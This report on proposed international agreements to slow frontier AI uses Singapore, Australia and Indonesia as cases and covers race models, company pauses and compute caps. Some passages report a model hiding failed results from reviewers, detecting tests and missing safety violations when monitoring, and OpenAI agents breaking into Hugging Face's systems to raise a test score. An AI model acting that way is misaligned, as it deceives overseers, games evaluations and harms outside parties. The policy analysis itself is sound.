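# International agreements to slow AI development and release, with Singapore, Australia and Indonesia as cases

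## What would be slowed, and what Singapore, Australia and Indonesia have at stake

An international agreement to slow AI would commit governments to making companies build or release the most capable AI systems later than competition would otherwise push them to. No such agreement was in force in December 2026. One current proposal comes from British Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who wants the G20, a group of large economies, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027.

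A binding agreement, usually a treaty, creates duties under international law for each state that accepts it. A non-binding agreement, such as a summit declaration or a memorandum between two agencies, records what governments intend. A government that abandons it loses credibility but breaks no law. The G20 has no power to make law, so a compact among its members would start as a declaration.

The argument over slowing AI is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build them. Other countries are involved mainly as customers, as suppliers of materials or as hosts for the computers. Singapore, Australia and Indonesia play all three roles, in different proportions.

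### From chip to user

Building a frontier model starts with a very large order for chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The buyers install tens of thousands of chips in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling, and the developer trains the model there. The chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, to improve its predictions. Further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Engineers call all this processing compute and count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Development here means all the work of training and improving a model, before and apart from its release.

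Next, the developer's staff, sometimes with outsiders, test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and for behaviour that nobody intended. The developer may then release the model, which means making it available to people outside the company. Usually the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet. A bank in Jakarta can run its customer service on a model whose weights never enter Indonesia, and the developer can still correct, restrict or withdraw that model.

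With an open-weight model the developer gives up that control. Anyone can download, copy and run the weights, so nobody can recall the model after release. The gap between open-weight models and the frontier has also narrowed. When the British government's AI Security Institute tested cyber skills, two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Holding back a closed model therefore delays access to similar capabilities only by months, unless the developers of open-weight models hold back too.

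Deployment means putting a model to use, whether through release or inside the developer's own organisation. Internal use has grown very quickly. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). A government that delays only a model's release does not restrict this internal use. In September a coalition of American advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the US Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026).

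Governments can delay AI development and release at every step, though the government involved usually differs from step to step. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring exporters to have a licence to send advanced semiconductors to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). The rule is aimed at China, whose companies train models on chips in overseas data centres, and will make that harder, as The Straits Times reported in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). It is motivated more by rivalry between states than by worry about safety, but waiting for a licence still delays a data-centre operator in Jakarta.

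A host government can also slow the construction of data centres. Singapore, which is short of land and power, imposed a moratorium on new data centres in 2019, according to the law firm Mallesons in *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application*, and lifted it three years later. Only the government with authority over a developer can readily order it to report or pause a training run or let outside testers in. For most frontier models, that is the US or Chinese government. Once a model is released, any government can act within its own borders. In January 2026 Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It restored access about three weeks later.

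The three countries can refuse a data centre or block a product, but they have hardly any power over the steps in between and cannot tell OpenAI when to start a training run.

### Why some want a slower pace, and others do not

The AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government, has stated the worry more plainly than most official bodies. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Earlier that year the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised "even them", as Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, set out their concerns in a four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI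 Security Institute* (2026).

They start from the fact that companies already use AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as writing that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". As AI systems take on more of the work, it speeds up, and people have less time to assess each new model. The models are also getting harder to monitor. Faisal reports some of the institute's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which hid failed results from reviewers and in 85% of runs suspected it was being examined. When given transcripts to review, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning written out along the way. A model that recognises a test may behave differently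 outside one, so good test results are less reassuring than they used to be.

De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote that present safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Governments could respond by slowing capabilities or by speeding up work on oversight and control, and the letter's argument does not settle which they should do.

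Burnham leans towards the second. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails for other governments to adopt: AI does what people want and people can step in when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves science and medicine while staying out of the hands of bad actors. None of these directly limits how fast companies develop or release AI. Independent checks could do so if governments agreed that no company may release a model until the checks are finished.

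In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Darren Jones, a former British minister, has called for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability.

One argument against slowing AI is that delay would postpone its benefits as well as its harms. Burnham himself expects AI to transform healthcare, create jobs and drive growth, and countries that badly need those things have the most reason to resent the wait. Some people also doubt the warnings. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes a letter in which Jones acknowledged that the debate ranges from warnings of the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype" by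 companies about to sell shares.

Governments also fear falling behind a rival. RAND, an American research organisation, has advised the United States to keep its options open and "secure geopolitical advantage" on the way to superintelligence, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. RAND also favours funding technology to verify possible agreements, so it is hardly calling for an unrestrained race. Still, a government that followed its advice would hesitate to give up the freedom to develop AI faster.

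### Three countries with different things to lose

Singapore has 6 million people, Australia about 28 million and Indonesia about 285 million. In 2025 their economies produced roughly US$0.6 trillion, US$1.8 trillion and US$1.4 trillion. Output per person in Singapore is close to twenty times Indonesia's. None of them has a company at the frontier of AI development.

**Singapore**'s economy relies on business passing through from elsewhere, and so does its AI industry. The country hosts more than 70 data centres with a combined capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts (Gonzales, *Singapore's AI Infrastructure Push*, 2026). OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million to a laboratory there that helps businesses and government bodies use existing AI systems. Since its moratorium on new data centres ended, the government has rationed new capacity. In August 2026 it provisionally awarded 50 megawatts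 each to four operators, chosen from more than 20 proposals, and it will review the need for another round in 18 to 24 months. *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026), a fact sheet from Singapore's Economic Development Board, lists strengthening the country's standing as a "trusted hub" for AI and data-centre investment as one aim of the exercise.

When the American chip rule came out, a government spokesperson called Singapore "a trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, promised that legitimate businesses would keep "trusted access" to critical AI infrastructure (CNA, 2026, *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure*). Singaporean buyers must still apply for a licence under the rule, while companies with headquarters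 or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its Singapore data centres without a licence. A slowdown that relied on chip restrictions could also burden Singaporean companies more than American ones operating there.

At the same time, Singapore's ministers ask for international rules more readily than most. Teo said in September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, and that no country can manage the problem alone (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). The same month the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that countries need common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution (CNA, 2026, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*). A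 year earlier he had described Singapore to the Security Council as a "tiny city state" (Balakrishnan, 2025, *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*), and a state that small has more to gain from common rules than from a contest of strength. Singapore also has some practice in speaking for other countries, since it convened the UN's Forum of Small States, which has about 108 members, as Teo noted in February (Teo, 2026, *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*).

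At home, Singapore has relied on guidance instead of a general AI law. Its Model AI Governance Framework is voluntary, though a 2024 statute bans deepfakes of candidates during elections. The framework dates from 2019 and has since been extended to generative AI and to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The government may be moving towards a firmer approach. In October 2026 it was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (CNA, 2026). A month later, a minister told Parliament about work with industry, regulators and foreign partners on standards for agents (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

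**Australia** has plenty of the land, energy and minerals that Singapore lacks. It mines more lithium than any other country, and it has copper and large deposits of rare earths. These go into a data centre's batteries, wiring and magnets more than into its chips, so they give Australia indirect influence over the AI supply chain. Its data-centre capacity had passed a gigawatt by 2024, and Amazon alone has pledged A$20 billion for more between 2025 and 2029. Australia is not among the five countries in the November chip rule, and if anything it stands to gain when companies look for somewhere politically safe to build.

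Australia's universities and its national science agency, CSIRO, do respected AI research. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 aims to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The plan also set aside an earlier proposal for ten mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. Australia relies instead on existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, and on a new AI Safety Institute. Britain's AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with the new institute in May 2026. Australia is gaining people who can test frontier models, but it has no general law that makes developers wait for the results.

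**Indonesia** first offers a large market. It has the world's fourth-largest population, and many of its people are young and online. It also mines more than half of the world's nickel, which is used in batteries, and is among the largest exporters of tin, the main ingredient of the solder that fixes chips to circuit boards. Its governments have used such resources as leverage before. Since 2020 Indonesia has banned exports of raw nickel ore to make foreign companies build smelters in the country.

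Indonesia's data centres amount to a few hundred megawatts, most of them around Jakarta. The ones that matter most to Singapore are on Batam, an Indonesian island about 20 kilometres across the strait, where land is cheaper and the government has set up a special economic zone for digital business. Singapore's moratorium sent developers looking for sites nearby, and Batam was one they found. A limit on data centres in one country can move them to the next, so an agreement that bound Singapore alone would encourage developers to look abroad again. The American rule covers both Singapore and Indonesia.

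The Indonesian government wants to use AI for development. Its national strategy, published in 2020 and running to 2045, prioritises health services, reform of the bureaucracy, education and research, food security, and mobility and smart cities. The government hopes to make Indonesia a developed country by 2045, the centenary of independence, so a delay of several years would leave less time to use AI toward that goal. Indonesia's AI rules are light. In a 2023 circular, a minister asked companies to follow ethical principles, but the circular carries no penalties of its own. Companies are, however, bound by a 2022 law on personal data. In 2025 the government began drafting presidential regulations on AI ethics and a national roadmap.

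Indonesian engineers also depend on open-weight models. The telecoms company Indosat and the technology group GoTo built Sahabat-AI, a family of models for Indonesian and local languages such as Javanese, by further training open-weight models from Google and Meta. Singapore developed its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages in much the same way. Nobody can take back an open-weight release, which makes it a concern for safety officials, but open-weight models may be the only ones that developers in Jakarta can train in Javanese without asking an American company for permission.

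## Why countries race and when an agreement can stop it

A government can believe that slower AI development would be better for everyone, including itself, and still push its own companies to go faster, because if it slows down and a rival does not, it loses ground and the world is hardly any safer. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps work out when governments get stuck like this and what an agreement would have to change.

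### Two states

In this example, two states can each restrain their AI developers or let them race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one state, counting everything it cares about, including safety, income and military strength. They are invented to illustrate the problem.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

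Both states prefer joint restraint, which gives each a payoff of 4, to a joint race, which gives each 2. Whether they can achieve joint restraint depends on what a state gains by racing alone.

Suppose a state gains 4 if both states restrain, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it restrains alone. A lead is worth having, but not as much as a safer world. A state that is certain the other will restrain will then restrain too, since 4 is more than 3. But if it thinks the other will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only when *p* is above two-thirds, so a government that is 60% sure of its rival will race, although both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and here an agreement mainly has to give each side good reason to expect the other to restrain.

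If racing alone is worth 5, racing has an expected value of 2 + 3*p, which is more than the 4*p from holding back, however sure the state is that its rival will hold back. Even a state that fully trusts its rival gains by cheating, because it gets 5 instead of 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement has to make racing less attractive. The expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty times the chance of being caught, must be above 1 to bring the 5 below 4. With a penalty of 2, the other party must detect racing more than half the time. With a penalty of 10, it must detect racing just over one time in ten.

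Even with a penalty, trust matters. Suppose the fine is 2, racing is detected three times in four, and any state caught racing is fined, whatever the other does. The expected penalty is 1.5, which reduces the payoff to 3.5 for racing alone and 0.5 for racing together. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a state does better to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. Here the confidence required is fairly low, anything above 50%.

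Fear of coming second makes restraint harder. If restraining alone is worth −4 instead of 0 in the first game, where racing alone paid 3, a country must be about 86% confident that the other will restrain itself, up from 67%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Two governments that agree on the technical danger could therefore behave differently if one is more afraid of falling behind.

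Governments have done better in the assurance game. States find it relatively easy to coordinate their actions but struggle to enforce an agreement that each would rather break, according to *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a lecture summary of work by the economist Scott Barrett.

### Ten countries

With more countries, free riding also becomes a problem. A state can decline to join an agreement and benefit when others restrain their developers, without restraining its own. Inspections cannot prevent this, because a state that never joined has broken no promise.

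Barrett has studied this problem since the 1990s, mostly as it applies to environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such a treaty. The treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) reduces the problem to simple arithmetic.

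In a hypothetical group of ten identical countries, each country that holds back gives up 2.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If *z* countries hold back, each of them gets *z* − 2.5 and each of the others gets *z*. No country will hold back alone, because it would give up 2.5 to gain 1. If all ten hold back, each gets 7.5.

If the countries that join a treaty decide together whether to restrain, two members would choose not to, because each would lose 0.5. Three members would each gain 0.5, and a treaty of three is stable. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop restraining because they would now lose by it, and the gain of the country that left falls from 0.5 to zero. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it would get 1.5 as a member and gets 3 by staying outside.

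So the treaty stops at three members. Each member has a net gain of 0.5, while each of the seven outsiders gets 3, so every country would like a treaty to exist but would rather that others join it. Together the ten countries get 22.5, compared with 75 under full cooperation.

If all ten countries joined and threatened to resume racing if any of them left, the threat would not be credible. Once one country had left, the other nine would still get 6.5 each from restraint and would get nothing if they carried out the threat. Barrett takes this problem seriously because diplomats can always meet again and talk each other out of a punishment that hurts them all. For payoffs like these, the limit is the same when countries face the choice repeatedly.

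Barrett also found that more countries join an agreement when they have less to gain from it. If each country gave up 9.5 by holding back, instead of 2.5, all ten would join, because nine members would not gain enough to continue without the tenth. But each would be only 0.5 better off. When the possible gain is large, a few members have enough reason to continue without the others, so the other countries can leave the restraint to them.

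In this version of the model, Barrett assumes that every country keeps every promise it makes, and the treaty still attracts only three members. Better inspections would therefore not bring in a fourth. More countries would join only if staying outside became less attractive, for example because of limits on trade with non-parties. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, includes such limits, and nearly every country has joined it.

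### Large countries and small ones

Barrett's example uses ten countries of equal size, which doesn't fit AI well because the countries involved are unequal. Adapting the reasoning to unequal countries gives rather different results.

Suppose that two of the ten countries are leaders. A leader that restrains its development gives up 3 and provides a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself. A leader restraining alone would therefore have a net loss of 1. If both restrain, each gives up 3 and receives 4, for a net gain of 1, and the arrangement ends if either leaves. Each of the eight small countries does so little frontier development that restraint would require it to give up only 0.5 and would provide every country with 0.1, so none has a reason of its own to join. Their absence makes little difference in this case, because the leaders' agreement produces a total gain of 34, compared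 with 38 if all ten restrain.

The small countries cannot replace a missing leader either. If all eight joined only one leader, that leader would gain 2.8 but lose 3. On these numbers, an agreement needs both leaders but can work without the small countries.

Whether real AI policy looks like this depends on what the parties want to limit. Since nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, a limit on the largest training runs could work with only those two governments, at least until developers elsewhere catch up, which may not take long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial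 general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's, in 37 countries. Most of them are far from the frontier, but a long pause by the leaders would give some of them time to catch up.

Efforts to keep a dangerous capability from becoming widely available are much more fragile, because a single state can undo the restraint of all the others by allowing an open-weight release.

A small state can also undo a limit on training by hosting the work that the parties have stopped. In the example of the two leaders, some of their developers might move to data centres in a country outside the agreement. If this cuts the benefit of each leader's restraint from 2 to 1.4, each leader receives 2.8 but gives up 3, and their agreement collapses. Barrett noted the same difficulty with ozone, where the treaty had to stop production from moving to countries that had not signed.

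Small states therefore matter mainly as places where restricted work could move. Construction moved to Batam during Singapore's moratorium, and training that the parties had stopped could similarly move to data centres in Singapore, Australia or Indonesia. The United States can limit this to some extent by refusing to license chip exports. But export controls cannot stop a company in Jakarta or Sydney from training a capable model on chips it already has and then publishing the weights.

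### What makes a race more dangerous

So far the choice has been whether to race, but in practice a developer also chooses how many precautions to take while it races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of that second choice.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

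In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. This chance rises with the number of teams, *n*, and their enmity, *e*. It falls when capability counts for more, because skimping on safety then gives a team less of an advantage.

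What the teams know about each other changes the result. With μ = 2 and full enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when every team knows the others' progress, because the leader then knows exactly how much caution its lead allows. At full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because the second team would find it worthwhile to compete if the leader were any more cautious. With two teams, halving enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 42% to about 23%.

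However, adding teams makes the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals. The model is extremely simple, with one race, one winner and no government, so its percentages are not forecasts.

Still, the finding on information makes an agreement harder to design. In the assurance game, information helps because each state needs to know whether the other is keeping its word. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, information about who is ahead does harm. Inspectors who visit a data centre to check on a limit may learn both, so a careful agreement would have them report whether a party has kept the limit and reveal as little as possible about its progress.

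A much more recent model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), estimates how much competition shortens a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that three companies racing each other would get through it in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. From these assumptions, the model calculates that a common rule maximising the companies' joint payoff would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to 6%.

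The three companies in the model hurry for two reasons. A catastrophe would ruin them all, so each bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Each month of delay also lowers a company's chance of becoming the commercial leader. A racing company therefore accepts another month's delay only if that month removes about 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require. Going from two companies to four shortens the takeoff from about 28 months to under 15 and raises the risk from 53% to 81%.

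Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, since nobody could get ahead. This is consistent with the warning about information, because rivals who see only the standings have a reason to hurry but lack the findings that would let them catch up. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can also read what they publish.

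### Is it really a race?

Some researchers think these models overstate the benefits of racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that states face a prisoner's dilemma over artificial general intelligence. It argues that racing harms the state that does it, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe, makes opponents more likely to race, and may win a smaller prize than enthusiasts suppose. If racing alone were worth 3 in the two-state table and racing together −1, a state should restrain itself whatever the other did, and no treaty would be necessary.

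This may well be right about the payoffs, since a country that loses control of an AI system suffers along with everyone else. But governments and companies act on what they believe the payoffs to be, and people often race even when it is risky for them personally. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) describes an experiment in which participants competed in a simplified AI race and could choose a faster, unsafe option. They chose it frequently even when the maximum private risk was 0.9. This is only modest evidence about governments, because a laboratory game is very different from a cabinet decision, but it suggests that telling the racers about the danger will not be enough to stop them.

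The objection also applies better to countries than to companies, because a company can gain from speed while other people bear most of the risk, as in Gan's model. If governments came to see racing as foolish, they could restrain their own companies without waiting for a treaty. An agreement would still be useful to a government that saw racing as foolish but was unsure whether its rivals did.

### What companies have managed on their own

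The companies have already tried some restraint, so there is a little evidence about how far it goes without an agreement between governments.

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month, AI company employees signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. Much as a game theorist would, the letter explains that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

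By early September, companies had made some temporary changes of pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". On 12 September, within about nine hours, the heads of the main American developers all called for a slower pace. Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and speed, and democratic governments would then seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

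The four men expressed support, but none promised a particular speed. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks and others also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei partly agrees. In the September essay, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and that if they slowed further, unrestrained Chinese projects would pull ahead. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles.

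OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. They cover safety controls and audits but include no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the audits to reduce risk somewhat but finds that the accord does not slow the race at all in the model, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

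On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

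Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is probably fair for Anthropic's commercial position, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities worldwide by only 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic held back one training run and carried on with its research. The company bears the whole burden of the delay and everyone shares a very small benefit, much like a country that restrains itself alone in Barrett's model.

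The waiting period could have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if developers kept to it throughout the takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed that legislation require 60 to 90 days, which would raise those delays to about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not really independent confirmation. They say the effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

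The case for acting alone is better than these estimates suggest. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that companies copy good practices from each other because recruits and customers ask for them. He calls this a "race to the top". It is plausible for practices like admitting evaluators, which takes away little of a company's lead, but copying a delay would take away much more. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only partway to that pace, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring.

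A conditional promise avoids some of this. Fudan University, in Shanghai, has published a summary of a report proposing a pause that would begin only when leading laboratories in several countries stopped together, subject to verification. No company would have to stop first and hope that others followed. Many treaties similarly take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them.

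Amodei hopes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown with China.

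## Limits on development: compute caps and capability thresholds

Before a model is built, governments can limit the computing power used to develop it, the chips that supply that power, or the capabilities developers may pursue. Each limit needs something to measure, someone to report it, and a consequence for exceeding the limit.

| Limit | What counts | Who reports | What follows past the line |
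|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total FLOP used to train one model | The developer, before training | The developer must notify a regulator, get permission or stop |
| Cluster size | Chips linked closely enough to train together | The owner, through its government | The chips go on a register and under monitoring |
| Chip stocks | New AI chips made each year | Chip makers | Production stops until the next year's allowance |
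| Ability | Results of tests for a named ability | The developer or outside testers | Work on more capable models pauses |

The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must assess and reduce the model's risks. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or expecting to cross it, which can happen while the company is still planning the run, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence of what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The threshold triggers duties but does not stop the training run, whereas a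 compute cap would use the same measurement to ban runs above a limit.

A limit on cluster size works indirectly. If governments know where all the large clusters are, a secret project has to use small ones and would take years. A limit on chip stocks would slow everyone at once, without anyone having to find out what a particular chip was used for. But a chip that runs an existing model for a hospital would count the same as a chip that trains a new model.

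### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

A developer can calculate training compute in advance. Each parameter (another name for a weight) takes part in about six operations for every token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Two of these go into making a prediction and four into working out how to adjust the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs

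6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is 3.6 times the European threshold.

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed halves every eight months, the amount needed to match this model would fall below the threshold after about 1.85 halvings (the base-2 logarithm of 3.6), or 15 months. A company could then train an equally capable model without crossing the threshold.

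The compute needed to reach a given capability probably halves in less than eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that this compute falls about tenfold each year, counting all stages of training, which means it halves about every 3.6 months. The paper gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Time to fall below 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to fall below 10²⁴ FLOP |
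|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 22 months | 62 months |
| 2.8× | 8 months | 15 months | 41 months |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 7 months | 19 months |
| 50× | 2.1 months | 4 months | 11 months |

The range is wide because companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which measures progress by the length of tasks that models can complete, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about 3.5 each year. At that rate, the compute needed to match the example model would drop below the European threshold in about a year.

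Progress may also have sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February, about seven times the earlier rate of 0.022.

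This does not translate directly into a new halving time, since larger training runs also reduce loss. There may also be a less alarming explanation for the fall. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition together. If so, much of the fall comes from a backlog and should slow once OpenAI has worked through it. Even if the backlog clears within a few months, it can make a cautious fixed threshold out of date before diplomats meet again.

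### The draft treaty from MIRI

Proposals for an international cap go back several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) included draft text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The proposed thresholds vary widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier plans, describes one by Bilge that would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Another, by Miotti and Wasil, would reserve everything above 10²⁴ for an international consortium.

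Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, have written a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they expect that building it with anything like present methods could kill everyone. Their treaty is therefore stricter than a slowdown requires, but governments could adopt the same mechanisms with looser limits.

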